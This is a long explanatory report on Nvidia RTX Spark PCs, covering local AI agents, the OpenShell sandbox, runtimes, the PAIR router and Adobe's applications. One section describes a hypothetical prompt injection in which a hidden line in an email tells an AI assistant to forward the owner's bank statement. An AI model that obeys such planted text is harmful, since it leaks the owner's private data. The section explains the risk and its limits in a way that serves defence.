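3. The program fetches the eight messages from Google, using the access the owner has granted it, and adds their text to the conversation.
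4. The model processes the longer conversation and either writes another tool call, for example to look up today's appointments, or gives its answer.
5. The program carries out any new call and returns the result. The loop ends when the model answers without calling a tool.

The model has no direct connection to the mail account. It can only receive text that the program has added to the conversation and output requests for the next step. Any firm limit on the agent therefore has to be outside the model, in the program or in Windows.

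The model also processes many more tokens in this loop than it generates. If the instructions and tool list take 8,000 tokens and each of eight emails takes 500, the model has to process 12,000 tokens to write a list of perhaps 200 tokens.

Long tasks are harder than short ones because mistakes add up. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time will finish a 20-step task without a mistake only about two times in three (0.98^20 ≈ 0.67). Agents can recover from some errors because the program reports failed steps to the model, which can then try something else. But they may miss mistakes that produce no error message, such as a wrongly sorted email.

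### Hermes Agent and OpenClaw

Hermes comes from Nous Research, an American company that also develops open models. The program is free and MIT-licensed, so anyone can use and change the code. According to its product page, *Hermes Agent*, people can reach it through Telegram, Discord, Slack, WhatsApp, Signal, email or a command line. The owner of an RTX Spark machine can therefore send it a job from a phone.

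Hermes keeps a memory between sessions and writes its own "skills", which are reusable instructions for tasks it has done before. It can also search the web, generate images and divide a task among sub-agents, each with its own command line, according to The Decoder's *Nous Research releases Hermes Desktop, an open-source AI agent for every platform*. Each sub-agent is a separate run of the same loop with a smaller job, so one might go through the newsletters in an inbox while another deals with the bills.

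Hermes has run directly on Windows since the beginning of June. The owner downloads an installer and then connects a model. In May, this meant setting up a second program, such as LM Studio or Ollama, to run the model. By early September, Hermes could set up the model with one click. NVIDIA's *Sparks Fly* (2026) explains that Hermes detects the graphics processor, picks a suitable model and settings, and runs the model through a built-in copy of llama.cpp.

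An owner can easily end up with an online model instead. The Hermes documentation suggests a command to run after installation that signs the user in to the Nous Portal, Nous Research's online service. The company says a single login provides a model, web search, image generation, speech and a browser. This is convenient but sends the agent's work to outside servers, so the local model is the better choice for anyone who bought the machine for privacy.

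OpenClaw is an open-source project that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger started in late 2025. By September it had more than 380,000 stars, which users give to projects they like, on GitHub, the main code-sharing website. NVIDIA calls it the largest AI project on the site. Like Hermes, it uses the owner's files and programs to automate everyday tasks. Its Windows app also makes it easier to choose a local model, but only on graphics processors with at least 24 GB of memory, so a 32 GB machine is close to the minimum on RTX Spark.

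The search company Perplexity offers a more finished product, Portable Computer, which came out in August for Nvidia's DGX Spark desktop computer. It connects to Gmail, Google Drive, Slack and GitHub. Nvidia says the local version uses a copy of Qwen3.8 27B with extra training for the purpose. Users can also pass difficult parts of a task to larger models in the cloud.

### What OpenShell restricts

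Programs on a PC normally run with the permissions of the person who started them. An agent that can run commands could therefore open that person's documents, delete folders and install software. An agent can contain its own checks, but a command it runs may get around them. A sandbox is safer because it enforces limits from outside the agent.

OpenShell is Nvidia's open-source sandbox for agents. In September, Nvidia made it part of a larger package, described in *NVIDIA Launches Open Agent Safety Platform to Secure Agents*. The user sets the rules for what an agent may reach, and OpenShell enforces them. Delgado gives the example of a developer who lets a coding agent edit and test everything in one code repository but keeps it out of the rest of the system. If the agent tried to open the developer's tax return, OpenShell would block it, whatever the model's reasoning.

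On Windows, OpenShell builds on Microsoft eXecution Containers (MXC), which Microsoft announced at its Build conference in June. Developers use MXC to specify what an agent may do, and Windows applies those limits with its own security mechanisms. According to Technology Record's *Nvidia and Microsoft partner to bring AI agents natively to Windows PCs*, the Windows controls verify identity, contain the agent's processes and enforce policy.

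NVIDIA's *Build Personal AI Agents on Windows PCs with New Tools* (2026) explains that OpenShell adds tools for writing and managing the rules, and can control which model receives a request. A user can keep certain material on the PC by having OpenShell send those requests to a local model. For requests that go to the cloud, it can obscure personal details, for instance by replacing a name with a placeholder. That protects names and phone numbers better than it protects a confidential business plan, which would still be recognisable without them.

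A sandbox also changes what the user has to approve. Without one, a cautious coding agent asks for permission at every step, and after many requests people tend to stop reading them. In Delgado's example, the developer decides once which repository the agent may use, and the agent then works there without asking. This is more practical, but it makes the original decision more important, because an owner who gives the agent access to the whole Documents folder gets little protection for anything in it.

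Portable Computer has a separate check that asks for permission before sending content to a cloud model. For Arc, a desktop agent from the business software company ServiceNow, an employer's IT department would normally set the rules instead of the user.

### What protection existed on launch day

Nvidia first offered OpenShell for personal agents in March, as part of NemoClaw, a package that combines OpenClaw with Nvidia's models. Nvidia acknowledged then that security and privacy concerns were growing as more people used such agents. NemoClaw ran on Linux and, from June, also on Windows PCs through the Windows Subsystem for Linux.

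The version for Windows itself took longer. In a subtitle of its June post, Nvidia described agent sandboxing on Windows as "now available", but this applied to developers who wanted to build it into their programs. According to the same post, OpenClaw and Hermes were still "looking to leverage" MXC and OpenShell.

The 13 October announcement was no clearer for buyers, as it listed better security through OpenShell and MXC among "new and upcoming" updates without distinguishing the two. Hermes gained OpenShell in the update Rastogi presented on 28 October, twelve days after the first laptops went on sale. On 1 December, Delgado announced that a beta version for Perplexity's Windows app would follow later that week, and that ServiceNow had built Arc on OpenShell from the start.

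| Agent | Maker | OpenShell on Windows |
|---|---|---|
| Hermes | Nous Research | Added in the 28 October update |
| OpenClaw | Open-source project | Plan announced in June; not a headline item in the October or December updates |
| Portable Computer | Perplexity | Beta announced on 1 December |
| Arc | ServiceNow | Part of the original design |

Buyers who installed Hermes on 16 October had other ways to contain it. In June, The Decoder listed five places where Hermes could run its commands: the PC itself, a Docker container, a Singularity container, another computer reached over a secure connection, or the cloud service Modal. A container is a closed-off environment on the same machine. It gives real protection, but the user has to know what it is and set it up. Running commands directly on the PC is simplest but has no such barrier. NemoClaw was another option for people comfortable with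 Linux.

Most launch-day buyers who took the simple route therefore probably ran their agent with roughly the same access to the PC as they had. In June, Nvidia had presented the security layer as part of the reason to run agents on Windows, so its late arrival in Hermes matters more than a late video effect would have.

### Sharing the graphics processor with an agent

An agent working through a long task competes for the PC's resources with the owner's other programs. If it runs a local model while the owner edits a video, both programs need the graphics processor and slow each other down.

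The NVIDIA App, which manages Nvidia's graphics settings, now lets the owner either prioritise the program on screen or give the background agent more of the processor so that it finishes sooner. The control is on the Advanced page under System. It works only if hardware-accelerated GPU scheduling, which lets the graphics processor manage more of its own work queue, is turned on in the Windows settings. Rastogi gives no measurements of how much either choice speeds up the favoured program or slows down the other.

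The setting allocates processor time, so it is unlikely to help when memory runs short. A model's weights take up the same amount of memory whatever the agent's priority. Bolt takes 22 GB, so on a 32 GB machine a large video project could run out of memory even with the agent at low priority.

Battery life is another problem for agents that run all day. Presenters at the Seoul event promised up to 18 hours of ordinary use, but less during heavy AI work. Partly for this reason, Walker recommends the compact desktops, which can stay at home and keep running scheduled tasks while the owner takes the laptop out. Hermes can also spread its sub-agents over several computers in the house with PAIR, one of Nvidia's developer tools.

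### An agent in Blender

Sorting email is a fairly easy test because the model only has to read and label short texts. Operating a complicated creative program is harder. Georgia Coggan tried this with Blender, a free 3D modelling and animation program, for Creative Bloq's *I used Nvidia RTX Spark's AI agent to run Blender*, published the day before the laptops went on sale.

Coggan used the Hermes agent on an ASUS ProArt P16 laptop with 32 GB of memory. The model, Qwen3.8 27B, ran locally. She picked Blender because she had no idea how to use it, and describes Photoshop as about the limit of her skills. She wanted to find out whether an agent could let a complete beginner start straight away, how quickly it worked and whether it could do a teammate's job.

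Coggan found the set-up straightforward. The article calls Hermes, OpenClaw and Perplexity "built-in" agents, but she still had to install Hermes by following instructions. The program then guided her through the next steps.

An agent can control a program like Blender in two main ways. It can look at screenshots and move the mouse, which H Company designed its Holo 3.1 models to do, or it can send commands directly. Blender accepts Python scripts, and a few lines are enough to add a cube, move a lamp or change a colour. Scripts are faster and more exact than clicking, but a script can run without errors and still produce an ugly scene. To notice that, the agent has to render the scene and check it with a model that can read images.

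The choice of model affected how long Coggan had to wait. At the speeds Nvidia measured, Qwen3.8 27B would take about 21 seconds to write a 600-token Blender script, plus any time spent reasoning first, while Bolt would take about 7 seconds. Bolt came out the day Creative Bloq published the article, so Coggan's test reflects what a buyer could do with an older, slower model.

Memory was tight as well. At 4 bits per parameter, Qwen3.8 27B takes 13.5 GB, leaving 18.5 GB for Windows, Blender and the model's record of the conversation. At 8 bits it would take 27 GB, too much for comfortable work on that machine.

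A beginner can judge whether an agent makes Blender easier to start using, but is less able to judge whether a 3D model is well built. An object can look right on screen and still have a surface an animator could not use. Creative Bloq said a creative professional would test several programs in more depth.

In Seoul, the presenters had connected Hermes to DaVinci Resolve, a video editor. 권 saw it pick out scenes showing Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, or the Golden Gate Bridge. It then cropped the picture to follow a person and turned a horizontal video into a vertical one, all from typed requests. These useful jobs take an editor a lot of clicking. But presenters at launch events choose the footage and the requests, and have usually tried them beforehand.

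At an earlier demonstration, in September, a presenter showed an agent with full access to a user's Google mail, calendar and documents. The agent was meant to report the day's priorities and offer to take over some of the work. *RTX Spark's local AI wants to be your chief of staff*, by another Creative Bloq writer, found the idea interesting but concluded that the agent was not yet ready to run an office and that part of the pitch was still "PowerPoint‑stage ambition".

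### What stays on the PC

In March Nvidia wrote that personal agents run "privately and for free" on its machines. In November Walker claimed privacy only for material that a local model processes. That narrower claim is correct, but it doesn't cover much of the work of an assistant that handles email, calendars and the web.

| What the agent does | What leaves the PC |
|---|---|
| Summarises a local file with a local model | Nothing needs to |
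| Sorts Gmail with a local model | Requests to Google, which already stores the mail |
| Takes a job through a messaging service | The request and the reply |
| Searches the web | The search terms, which may reveal what the task is about |
| Hands a difficult step to a cloud model | All the text sent with that step |

For a Gmail user, a local model prevents a second company from receiving the messages, though Google still has them. 권 points out that the model itself runs offline but the agent needs an internet connection to reach Gmail, so someone on a plane could have it summarise saved documents but not check for new mail.

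Cloud models are the largest exception, because the difficult steps that agents send to them may well involve the longest and most sensitive documents. Perplexity's request for permission is a sensible safeguard. In one of Nvidia's examples, Portable Computer searches two years of brokerage statements and tax returns for avoidable fees "without a document ever reaching a chatbot". That holds as long as the user declines when the program asks to use a larger model.

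In another of the examples, the agent does its analysis on the PC, then posts its findings to a company's Slack channel. This sends what may be the most sensitive part of the work off the PC.

### Agents that follow the wrong instructions

Keeping data on the PC doesn't protect an agent from misleading text. A model receives the owner's request and the contents of an email in the same stream of tokens, and it can't always tell instructions from material it should only read. An attacker can exploit this through prompt injection, which means putting instructions in a message, web page or document that the agent is likely to open.

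Suppose one of the eight emails contains a line, perhaps in white letters on a white background, that tells any AI assistant to forward the latest bank statement to a certain address. The owner sees an ordinary newsletter, but the model receives the hidden line with the rest of the text. If the model follows it and the agent is allowed to send mail, the agent sends the statement from the owner's own account. Running the model on the laptop doesn't prevent this. An agent with a lasting memory might also save the instruction and act on it again in a later session.

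Nvidia accepts that this can happen. In its June post, it mentions "real prompt injection risks" for agents that handle personal files and programs, and says that MXC keeps them from reaching the full system. That limits the damage but doesn't prevent the agent from being deceived. In the email example, the sandbox could stop the agent from opening a password file elsewhere on the disk. It probably would not stop the agent from forwarding the statement, because the owner has allowed it to read and send mail through Google.

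The rules can be stricter than that. Google lets a user give a program permission to read mail but not send it. An agent with only that permission can still sort an inbox, and it could save its replies as text for the owner to check and send. The agent in the September demonstration instead had full access to the account.

OpenShell therefore suits programming better than office work. A coding agent can do its job inside one folder, and a developer who keeps earlier versions of the code can undo most of what goes wrong there. An email assistant has to read messages from strangers, and if it sends one of them a bank statement, the owner can't get it back.

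## Developer tools for running models locally: llama.cpp, Llama Windows and PAIR

An agent program such as Hermes passes text to a second program, called a runtime, which runs the model and returns the answer. Buyers of an RTX Spark machine usually have to install these programs themselves. TWiT's *Local AI on RTX Spark* (2026), a write-up of a programme by the Windows journalist Paul Thurrott, notes that the machines come with few AI features switched on. The owner needs an application, a runtime and a model, though many applications include a runtime.

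### From model file to application

Models for home use usually come as GGUF files, which hold the weights, the table for turning text into tokens, and the settings a runtime needs. llama.cpp, the best-known runtime for these files, loads the weights into memory and does the calculation for each token. It runs models from many companies, not only Meta's Llama models, and works on Apple, AMD, Intel and Nvidia hardware.

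vLLM does the same job, but its developers designed it for servers with many users. It handles many requests together, so each parameter it fetches from memory can serve several of them. One person chatting with a model gains little from this. Five sub-agents working at the same time could gain much more.

Ollama and LM Studio are easier to use than llama.cpp because they handle settings and model downloads. Both build on llama.cpp, according to NVIDIA's introduction to the software, so their users usually get its improvements once the two programs adopt the new version. Unsloth's software can also train a model further on the user's own examples.

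All these programs can act as a local server, which receives requests from other software on the same PC. A request contains the name of a model and the conversation so far, and the server returns the model's answer. Most local servers accept the request format that OpenAI created for its cloud models. A developer can therefore often move an application from the cloud to the PC by changing the server address and model name, although the smaller model may not do the work as well. In an example on the llama.cpp website, one command starts the server, and a plugin lets the coding agent Pi find the model without further settings.

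Developers who sell software may not want to ask customers to install a server first. Microsoft offers them Windows ML, a framework for running models within an application on AMD, Intel, Nvidia or Qualcomm processors. Tarnouskaya (2026), in *AI Development on Windows*, announced on 7 October that Windows ML could now run GGUF files through llama.cpp. Windows ML can therefore run most new open models soon after their release, but the feature is experimental, so building a product on it now would be risky.

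### Llama Windows

Llama Windows lets users run llama.cpp from an icon in the system tray, beside the Windows clock. Hugging Face, which runs the main website for sharing open models, made it with the llama.cpp team. Nvidia included it in the October announcement, and by 23 November it was in the Microsoft Store, free and open-source. *Run local models in your .NET apps with Llama on Windows* (Quintanilla, 2026) describes how to set it up.

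The installation adds the tray program and a llama.cpp server that it manages. The user still has to download a model, either one that Llama Windows recommends for the PC's hardware or one of thousands of others found by searching Hugging Face. After picking a model family, the user chooses a size and a level of quantization. An indicator beside each version shows how well it fits the machine. Quintanilla chooses a 4-bit version of Google's Gemma 4 E4B, which the program labels "Balanced".

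The user then sets the context length, again with a guide to how much memory it needs. The indicators only concern the hardware and can't show whether a model is good at the user's task. A beginner will probably just take one of the recommended models.

The user can chat by opening a browser page or pressing Alt+Space in any program. Other software can reach the same model through port 9931 on the PC, using OpenAI's request format without needing an access key. The requests stay on the machine.

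Llama Windows loads a model when a program first needs it and removes it from memory after five idle minutes, a limit users can change. This suits RTX Spark's shared memory. The disadvantage is a short wait at the next request while the model reloads, which would take more than four seconds for Bolt on a drive that reads 5 GB per second. Llama Windows stores models in Hugging Face's standard folder, where other tools can find them, so users don't always need a second copy of a large file.

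Setting up local AI no longer takes much skill. In *As a relative AI novice, I set up free local AI*, Hunt (2026) describes getting a model running on a Windows laptop in about five minutes. Large models take longer because of the download. Bolt's 22 GB would take about half an hour at 100 megabits per second.

### How PAIR sends a request to another computer

Nvidia's Personal AI Router (PAIR) is a free, open-source program that shares work between the computers on a home network by sending each request to one of them. More than half of American households have at least two PCs, according to Nvidia, and most of those PCs are idle for much of the day. Nvidia released a beta version in early September and promised the finished version in the October announcement.

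Suppose Hermes runs on an RTX Spark laptop, and a gaming desktop with an RTX 5090 graphics card stands in another room. Both computers have PAIR, Ollama and the same model. A request would travel as follows, according to NVIDIA's documentation and a technical post by NVIDIA's engineers:

1. Hermes sends the request to Ollama's usual address on the laptop. PAIR has taken over that address, so Hermes needs no changes.
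2. PAIR checks which model the request needs. It then looks for computers that it can reach, that have a suitable runtime switched on, and that already hold that exact model.
3. If the owner has picked a machine by hand, PAIR uses it. Otherwise it prefers the one with the least work waiting. It also considers how busy each graphics processor is, so it is less likely to choose the desktop while someone is playing a game on it.
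4. The laptop encrypts the request and sends it to the desktop, where Ollama runs the model.
5. The answer returns over the same encrypted connection, and Hermes receives it as if it had come from the laptop.

When PAIR chooses a machine for a request, it counts the requests it has just sent out. Otherwise, if five sub-agents sent requests at the same moment, all five might go to the machine that had been idle a second earlier.

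The computers find each other with mDNS, which many printers also use to announce themselves on a home network. A computer gets no access until the owner invites it and types a six-digit PIN on the other machine. After that, each computer proves its identity with a digital certificate whenever they connect. Nvidia warns that the PIN is a convenience and not strong protection, so people should pair computers only on a network they trust, rather than on shared Wi-Fi such as that in a student residence.

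PAIR runs on Windows 11, Linux and macOS. The beta supported GeForce cards from the RTX 20 series onwards, Nvidia workstation cards of the same generations, the DGX Spark desktop and Macs with an M4 chip or newer. A computer that only sends requests doesn't need a graphics processor. All RTX Spark laptops use Windows on Arm, which the installation guide by NVIDIA (2026) labelled "experimental" in September. NVIDIA's product page now includes RTX Spark among the supported devices. It also lists llama.cpp and vLLM as runtimes, while the beta worked only with Ollama and LM Studio.

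### What PAIR can't speed up

PAIR doesn't combine the memory of several computers, so two machines with 32 GB each still can't run a model that needs 50 GB. Delgado describes a different Nvidia system for that, in which up to eight DGX Spark desktops pool their memory over fast network cables to run a single very large model.

PAIR runs each request from start to finish on one computer, so a single request gets no faster unless PAIR happens to send it to a faster machine. If the desktop goes to sleep halfway through an answer, PAIR can't move the request to another computer, and the agent would presumably have to send it again. Each computer also needs its own copy of the model.

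If PAIR sends the next step of an agent's task to another computer, that computer lacks the KV cache from the previous step and has to process the whole conversation from the beginning. The selection rules in Nvidia's documentation don't favor the machine that handled the previous step, so reprocessing a long conversation could use up some of the time saved in the queue.

Nvidia tested PAIR with Hermes and the model Qwen3.6 35B. Hermes had to go through an invented household inbox and decide what the family should do that evening, later in the week or not at all. It divided the evidence among five sub-agents, then combined their findings into one plan. An RTX Spark laptop took 18 minutes on average alone, and 8 minutes 48 seconds together with a DGX Spark and a computer with an RTX 5090.

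Three machines can't be expected to finish three times as fast, because only part of the job can run in parallel. But the test omits an obvious comparison with the RTX 5090 alone. That card has much faster memory than the laptop, and at 4 bits per parameter Qwen3.6's 17.5 GB of weights fit in it easily. An owner might do nearly as well by sending the whole job to the desktop. Nvidia calls the test an "unofficial, configuration-specific" demonstration.

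### How Switchyard chooses a model

PAIR leaves the choice of model to the agent. NeMo Switchyard, an open-source library that developers build into their agents, makes that choice and can do so separately for each step of a task. An agent planning a holiday might use a large cloud model to compare two complicated itineraries and a small local model to put the dates into a calendar. Developers decide how Switchyard should weigh quality, speed and cost.

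| | PAIR | Switchyard |
|---|---|---|
| What it chooses | The computer | The model |
| Where the request can go | Paired computers on the home network | Local models or cloud services |
| Main benefit | Less waiting when several requests arrive together | Lower bills for cloud models |
| Effect on the answer | None intended | A cheaper model may give a worse one |

The two could work together. Switchyard would pick a local model, and PAIR would pick the computer to run it.

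The published savings figures come from Nvidia and its partners. In Nvidia's internal benchmarks, Switchyard completed tasks at nearly a third of the cost of using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 alone, with similar accuracy. LangChain, which makes tools for building agents, ran 145 tasks and sent only 7% of the requests to a top model. The cost fell by 74%, but accuracy fell by 6%.

LangChain's result gives a rough idea of what a local model could save. Its bill fell to 26% of the original, with 7% of requests still going to the top model. If all requests had cost about the same on that model, those 7% accounted for 7 points of the remaining bill, and the cheaper requests accounted for the other 19. Running the cheaper requests on the owner's PC would have removed those 19 points, cutting the original bill by 93%. The owner would only benefit if the local model did the work as well as LangChain's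 cheaper model.

Rastogi reports that Hermes gained Switchyard on 28 October, in the same update as OpenShell. ServiceNow's Arc agent also uses Switchyard. Owners who want to keep private documents at home need a routing rule based on more than difficulty and price.

### Which speed claims apply to RTX Spark

Nvidia has published several figures for faster local models during 2026, most of them for other hardware.

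| Claimed speed-up | Hardware | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| llama.cpp, up to 1.9 times | GeForce RTX 5090 | Includes better speculative decoding and faster processing of the prompt |
| vLLM, 1.2 times | RTX PRO 6000 workstation card | New code for attention layers, among other changes |
| vLLM, up to 1.4 times | DGX Spark clusters | Same changes |
| vLLM, 2.6 times | DGX Spark | Qwen3.6 35B, compared with Unsloth's earlier 4-bit version |
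| PAIR, about 2 times | RTX Spark laptop with two other machines | Five sub-agents, compared with the laptop alone |

The figure buyers are most likely to see, 1.9 times, doesn't come from an RTX Spark machine. Some of the improvement should carry over because both graphics processors use the Blackwell architecture. Tarnouskaya describes work by Microsoft and Nvidia on llama.cpp that included combining small calculations and scheduling the two processors better. These changes reduce arithmetic and waiting, but RTX Spark's slower memory limits how fast it generates text, so it should benefit mainly when processing long prompts.

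Results from DGX Spark are a better guide. The Decoder's *Nvidia pitches RTX Spark as the chip that finally makes local AI* reports that the best version of RTX Spark is the same chip as the one in DGX Spark. A thin laptop may have to run it at lower power, though, and the cheaper versions have fewer graphics cores. NVIDIA's June figure of 2.6 times also depends on a new version of the model file, so someone who updates vLLM but keeps the old file probably won't get the full gain.

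Nvidia's comparison with a Mac is of little use to someone choosing between an RTX Spark laptop and a MacBook Pro. In March, Nvidia tested a desktop PC with an RTX 5090 against a desktop Mac with an M3 Ultra chip. Each ran one request at a time, with a 1,024-token prompt and a 128-token answer, but an agent's prompt is often ten times as long.

Nvidia's speed test on a Surface laptop and Chiappetta's independent benchmarks are better guides to RTX Spark itself. The 18-minute time for a household inbox may also help a buyer, because it includes the reading and waiting that a tokens-per-second figure omits.

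### Windows on Arm and Linux

*NVIDIA RTX Spark Windows 11 laptops launch on Friday, Oct. 16* lists PyTorch and all of Nvidia's CUDA libraries as ready for Windows at launch. Microsoft had also improved support for Triton, a programming language for graphics processors that many PyTorch projects rely on. Developers can therefore run and train models in Windows, unless a project needs a Python package that still lacks support.

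Other software, including NemoClaw, still needed Linux or the Windows Subsystem for Linux (WSL), and vLLM has traditionally needed Linux. Rastogi writes that Liquid AI's new LFM3 models run on RTX Spark through both llama.cpp and vLLM, but doesn't say whether vLLM runs directly in Windows. WSL is probably the better starting point for a developer following a vLLM guide.

Since 1 December, owners have also been able to install two versions of Linux, Ubuntu and Omarchy, directly on some RTX Spark laptops. Delgado calls both experimental and warns that compatibility varies with the device and the task. Ubuntu has a list of compatible machines, while Omarchy so far works only on ASUS and Dell models.

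Before installing Linux, the owner should install all Windows updates, because they include firmware that Linux needs. ASUS laptops also need updates from the ASUS app. Linux installs from a USB drive and can leave Windows in place. Nvidia points users to guides for llama.cpp, Ollama and training software. Several of these guides were written for DGX Spark, which already runs Linux.

Developers who use DGX Spark at work may find this convenient because they can keep the same tools on a laptop. Most other owners have little reason to replace Windows yet, and Photoshop and Premiere don't run natively on Linux. Anyone who wants to try Ubuntu can install it alongside Windows and switch back if something doesn't work.

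## Adobe and other creative applications

Many of the photographers, designers and video editors Nvidia hopes to win over with RTX Spark work in Adobe's programs. Just before the launch, Moon reported that Adobe had "rearchitected" the image editor Photoshop, the video editor Premiere and the Substance 3D family of programs for the new chip.

Adobe rebuilt programs for Arm, so that Windows doesn't have to translate their instructions, and moved calculations from the main processor to the graphics processor. Buyers could use native betas of Photoshop and Premiere from the day the laptops went on sale. Adobe was still only previewing Photoshop's new graphics engine at its MAX conference in November, almost four weeks later.

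### What moved to the graphics processor

A Photoshop file is usually a stack of layers, for example a photograph with a colour correction above it and some text on top. To show the picture, Photoshop has to combine the layers, which is called compositing. For an ordinary layer, it calculates the colour of each pixel like this:

result = opacity × layer's colour + (1 − opacity) × colour below

Blending a white layer (brightness 255) at 25% opacity over black (0) gives a dark grey with a brightness of about 64 (0.25 × 255). Completely redrawing a 50-megapixel photograph with 20 full layers takes a billion of these blends. They suit a graphics processor because no pixel's result depends on its neighbours, so thousands of cores can work at the same time.

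Adobe's *Your creative work, supercharged* (2026), published when Nvidia unveiled the chip, promised a Photoshop with graphics-processor compositing "at its core". It would also have HDR, new oil and watercolour brushes, and live filters, which update the picture while the user adjusts them. In *Adobe RTX Spark*, Stout names two filters that users would be able to apply directly on the canvas: Gaussian Blur, and Light Leaks, which imitates stray light in a film camera.

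Filters benefit from a GPU because they require so many calculations. Gaussian Blur, for example, replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it. If the blur reaches 50 pixels in every direction, the average covers a square of 101 × 101, or 10,201 pixels. Programs normally blur horizontally and then vertically, which takes only 202 multiplications per pixel for each colour. A 50-megapixel picture still needs about ten billion multiplications for each of the three colours, and the program has to repeat them whenever the user moves the slider.

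Premiere decodes each compressed frame, applies effects and colour corrections, combines the tracks, and displays the result or compresses it for export. Adobe promised a new version of this whole sequence for RTX Spark. Adobe also runs Premiere's AI functions with TensorRT, Nvidia's software for preparing a trained neural network for a particular graphics processor. TensorRT merges steps that the processor can do together and picks the fastest way to do each one. Stout reports that the chip speeds up the most demanding texturing steps in Substance 3D Painter, which adds colours and materials to the surfaces of 3D models.

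### What shared memory saves

A 50-megapixel layer with 16 bits for each of four values (red, green, blue and opacity) takes 400 MB, so 20 full layers take 8 GB. On a PC with a separate graphics card, the card needs its own copy of whatever it works on. Copying all 8 GB over a connection that carries 32 GB per second would take a quarter of a second, long enough to make a slider feel slow. Programs can avoid most of this delay by copying only the parts that have changed.

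A 4K video frame in the same format takes 66 MB, so each track needs 2 GB per second at 30 frames per second. If one effect runs on the main processor and the next on the graphics card, every frame has to cross the connection between them. On RTX Spark, both processors can work on the same copy, but the program has to be written for this. Otherwise, it may still copy frames from one part of the shared memory to another. In its May post, Adobe mentioned unified memory as a basis for Premiere's new pipeline but not for Photoshop's.

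The amount of memory probably matters more than the copying. Walker says RTX Spark can render 3D scenes of more than 90 GB in real time, far more than the 32 GB of memory on an RTX 5090. Only the models with 128 GB of memory can do this. A project small enough to fit on a powerful graphics card may well run faster there, since the card's memory is faster.

Walker also mentions smooth editing of 4:2:2 video, a format that many professional cameras record. It stores the brightness of every pixel, but each pair of neighbouring pixels shares its colour information. Two pixels therefore take four numbers instead of six, which cuts the data by a third with little visible loss.

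### Native versions for Arm

Adobe added more native programs in the month after the launch.

| Program | At the laptop launch, 16 October | By 18 November |
|---|---|---|
| Photoshop | Native beta | Native support for raw photos; faster Remove tool; new image engine previewed |
| Premiere | Native beta | More AI functions and professional video formats accelerated |
| Substance 3D Painter | Promised "soon" | Native public beta, version 12.2 |
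| Illustrator and InDesign | Not among the launch items | Native versions available |

Photoshop uses a component called Camera Raw to open raw files, which contain the camera's sensor data before any processing. According to Walker, the November update let photographers work with these files without emulation. The native beta therefore lacked this support at launch.

Adobe's release notes for the desktop version of Premiere now include native support for RTX Spark, so that support has apparently left beta. Premiere also now requires a minimum amount of graphics memory, which the shared memory pool should easily provide. In May Adobe also promised an RTX Spark version of Substance 3D Stager, a program for arranging and lighting 3D scenes, but Walker's November account covers only Painter.

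### Where the AI functions run

Some of Photoshop's AI runs on Adobe's servers rather than on an RTX Spark laptop's own chip. This includes Adobe's main image generator, Firefly, and the models from other companies that Photoshop offers, such as Google's Gemini. Firefly generates the new content that Photoshop's Generative Fill paints into a selected area and the new frames that Premiere's Generative Extend adds to lengthen a clip.

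The table lists the functions that Adobe or Nvidia accelerated for RTX Spark and the main new functions in Photoshop 28.0, which Adobe released on 10 November. The Photoshop descriptions come from Adobe (2026). A dash means Adobe's overview doesn't specify where the model runs.

| Function | What it does | Where its model runs | Status on 16 October | By 18 November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Premiere** | | | | |
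| Enhance Speech | Makes recorded voices clearer | PC | Existing function | Accelerated |
| Object Mask | Selects a person or object and follows it through a shot | PC | Existing function | Accelerated |
| Scene Edit Detection | Finds the cuts in a finished video | PC | Existing function | Accelerated |
| Auto Reframe | Crops a video to a new shape around its subject | PC | Existing function | Accelerated |
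| **Photoshop** | | | | |
| Remove tool | Removes an object and fills the gap | PC or Adobe's servers | Existing function | Accelerated |
| Removal of related elements | Also removes the object's shadow, reflection or smoke | – | Not yet released | Released |
| Relight | Adds up to three adjustable lights to a photo | – | Not yet released | Released |
| Generative Restyle | Turns an edit made with a text prompt into sliders | Probably servers | Not yet released | Released |
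| Generative Recompose | Rearranges a picture for a different shape | – | Not yet released | Released |

RTX Spark buyers get faster versions of these AI functions, but none of the functions seems to require RTX Spark. Those in Premiere also work on other computers, and Adobe doesn't limit the new Photoshop functions to Nvidia's chip.

The Remove tool is the clearest example of Adobe moving generative AI from its servers to the PC. The user paints over an unwanted object, such as a lamp post, and the model generates a matching background. In April, Adobe community manager MeredithStotzner (2026) explained how to run the tool locally in *Remove Tool On-Device Generative AI Model (Beta)*. The user opens the tool's Mode menu, chooses "Device" and downloads a model of about 5 GB. The tool then works offline, and the user can switch back to the cloud at any time.

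The tool had high hardware requirements. Nvidia users needed an RTX 30 series card or newer with at least 14 GB of graphics memory, and Mac users needed an M1 Max or better with 24 GB. One forum member replied that Photoshop wouldn't let him download the model, although his machine met the requirements. According to Adobe's release notes (2026), Photoshop checks the hardware automatically before the download. Walker reports that by November, Photoshop was also using TensorRT to speed up the tool on RTX Spark.

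Local processing helps people who edit confidential pictures or work with a poor internet connection. It doesn't change much for someone who mainly uses Generative Fill, which still runs on a server. Photoshop has a panel showing how many of the subscription's generative credits each function uses.

### How an agent edits in Photoshop

Adobe has its own assistant, Creative Agent, which carries out several editing steps from one request. At its MAX conference on 10 November, Adobe (2026) extended it to Premiere, Illustrator, InDesign, After Effects and the video-review service Frame.io. In Premiere it can apply an effect to every clip in a sequence or adjust the colour and exposure of the whole sequence at once.

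Adobe also previewed a way for other companies' agents to work in Photoshop, Illustrator, Premiere and After Effects. It uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets a program give an agent a list of tools. The agent edits the project file on the user's computer and leaves the file's layers editable. An agent that also has access to Google Drive and Slack could read a client's brief, edit the picture and share the result with colleagues.

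Nvidia showed visitors to MAX a related set-up, in which Hermes connects Photoshop to ComfyUI, a program for generating images and video. Walker writes that it can animate a still image entirely on the PC by isolating the subject, defining its motion and generating the video. With a photograph of a boat in a harbour, the steps might be these:

1. The user opens the photograph and types: "Make the boat rock gently and keep the harbour still."
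2. The model returns a call to Photoshop's tool for selecting the main subject. Photoshop selects the boat and reports back to the agent.
3. The agent has Photoshop copy the boat to a new layer and fill the gap it leaves in the water. The user can now see two layers and repair a badly cut edge by hand.
4. The agent exports the picture and sends it to ComfyUI with a description of the movement. A video model generates a clip of a few seconds.
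5. The user watches the clip and asks for slower rocking. The agent changes the description and has ComfyUI generate the clip again, but leaves the Photoshop file alone.

Photoshop has long had recorded actions, which replay the same steps on one picture after another. An agent can choose different steps for each picture, which makes it more flexible but less predictable.

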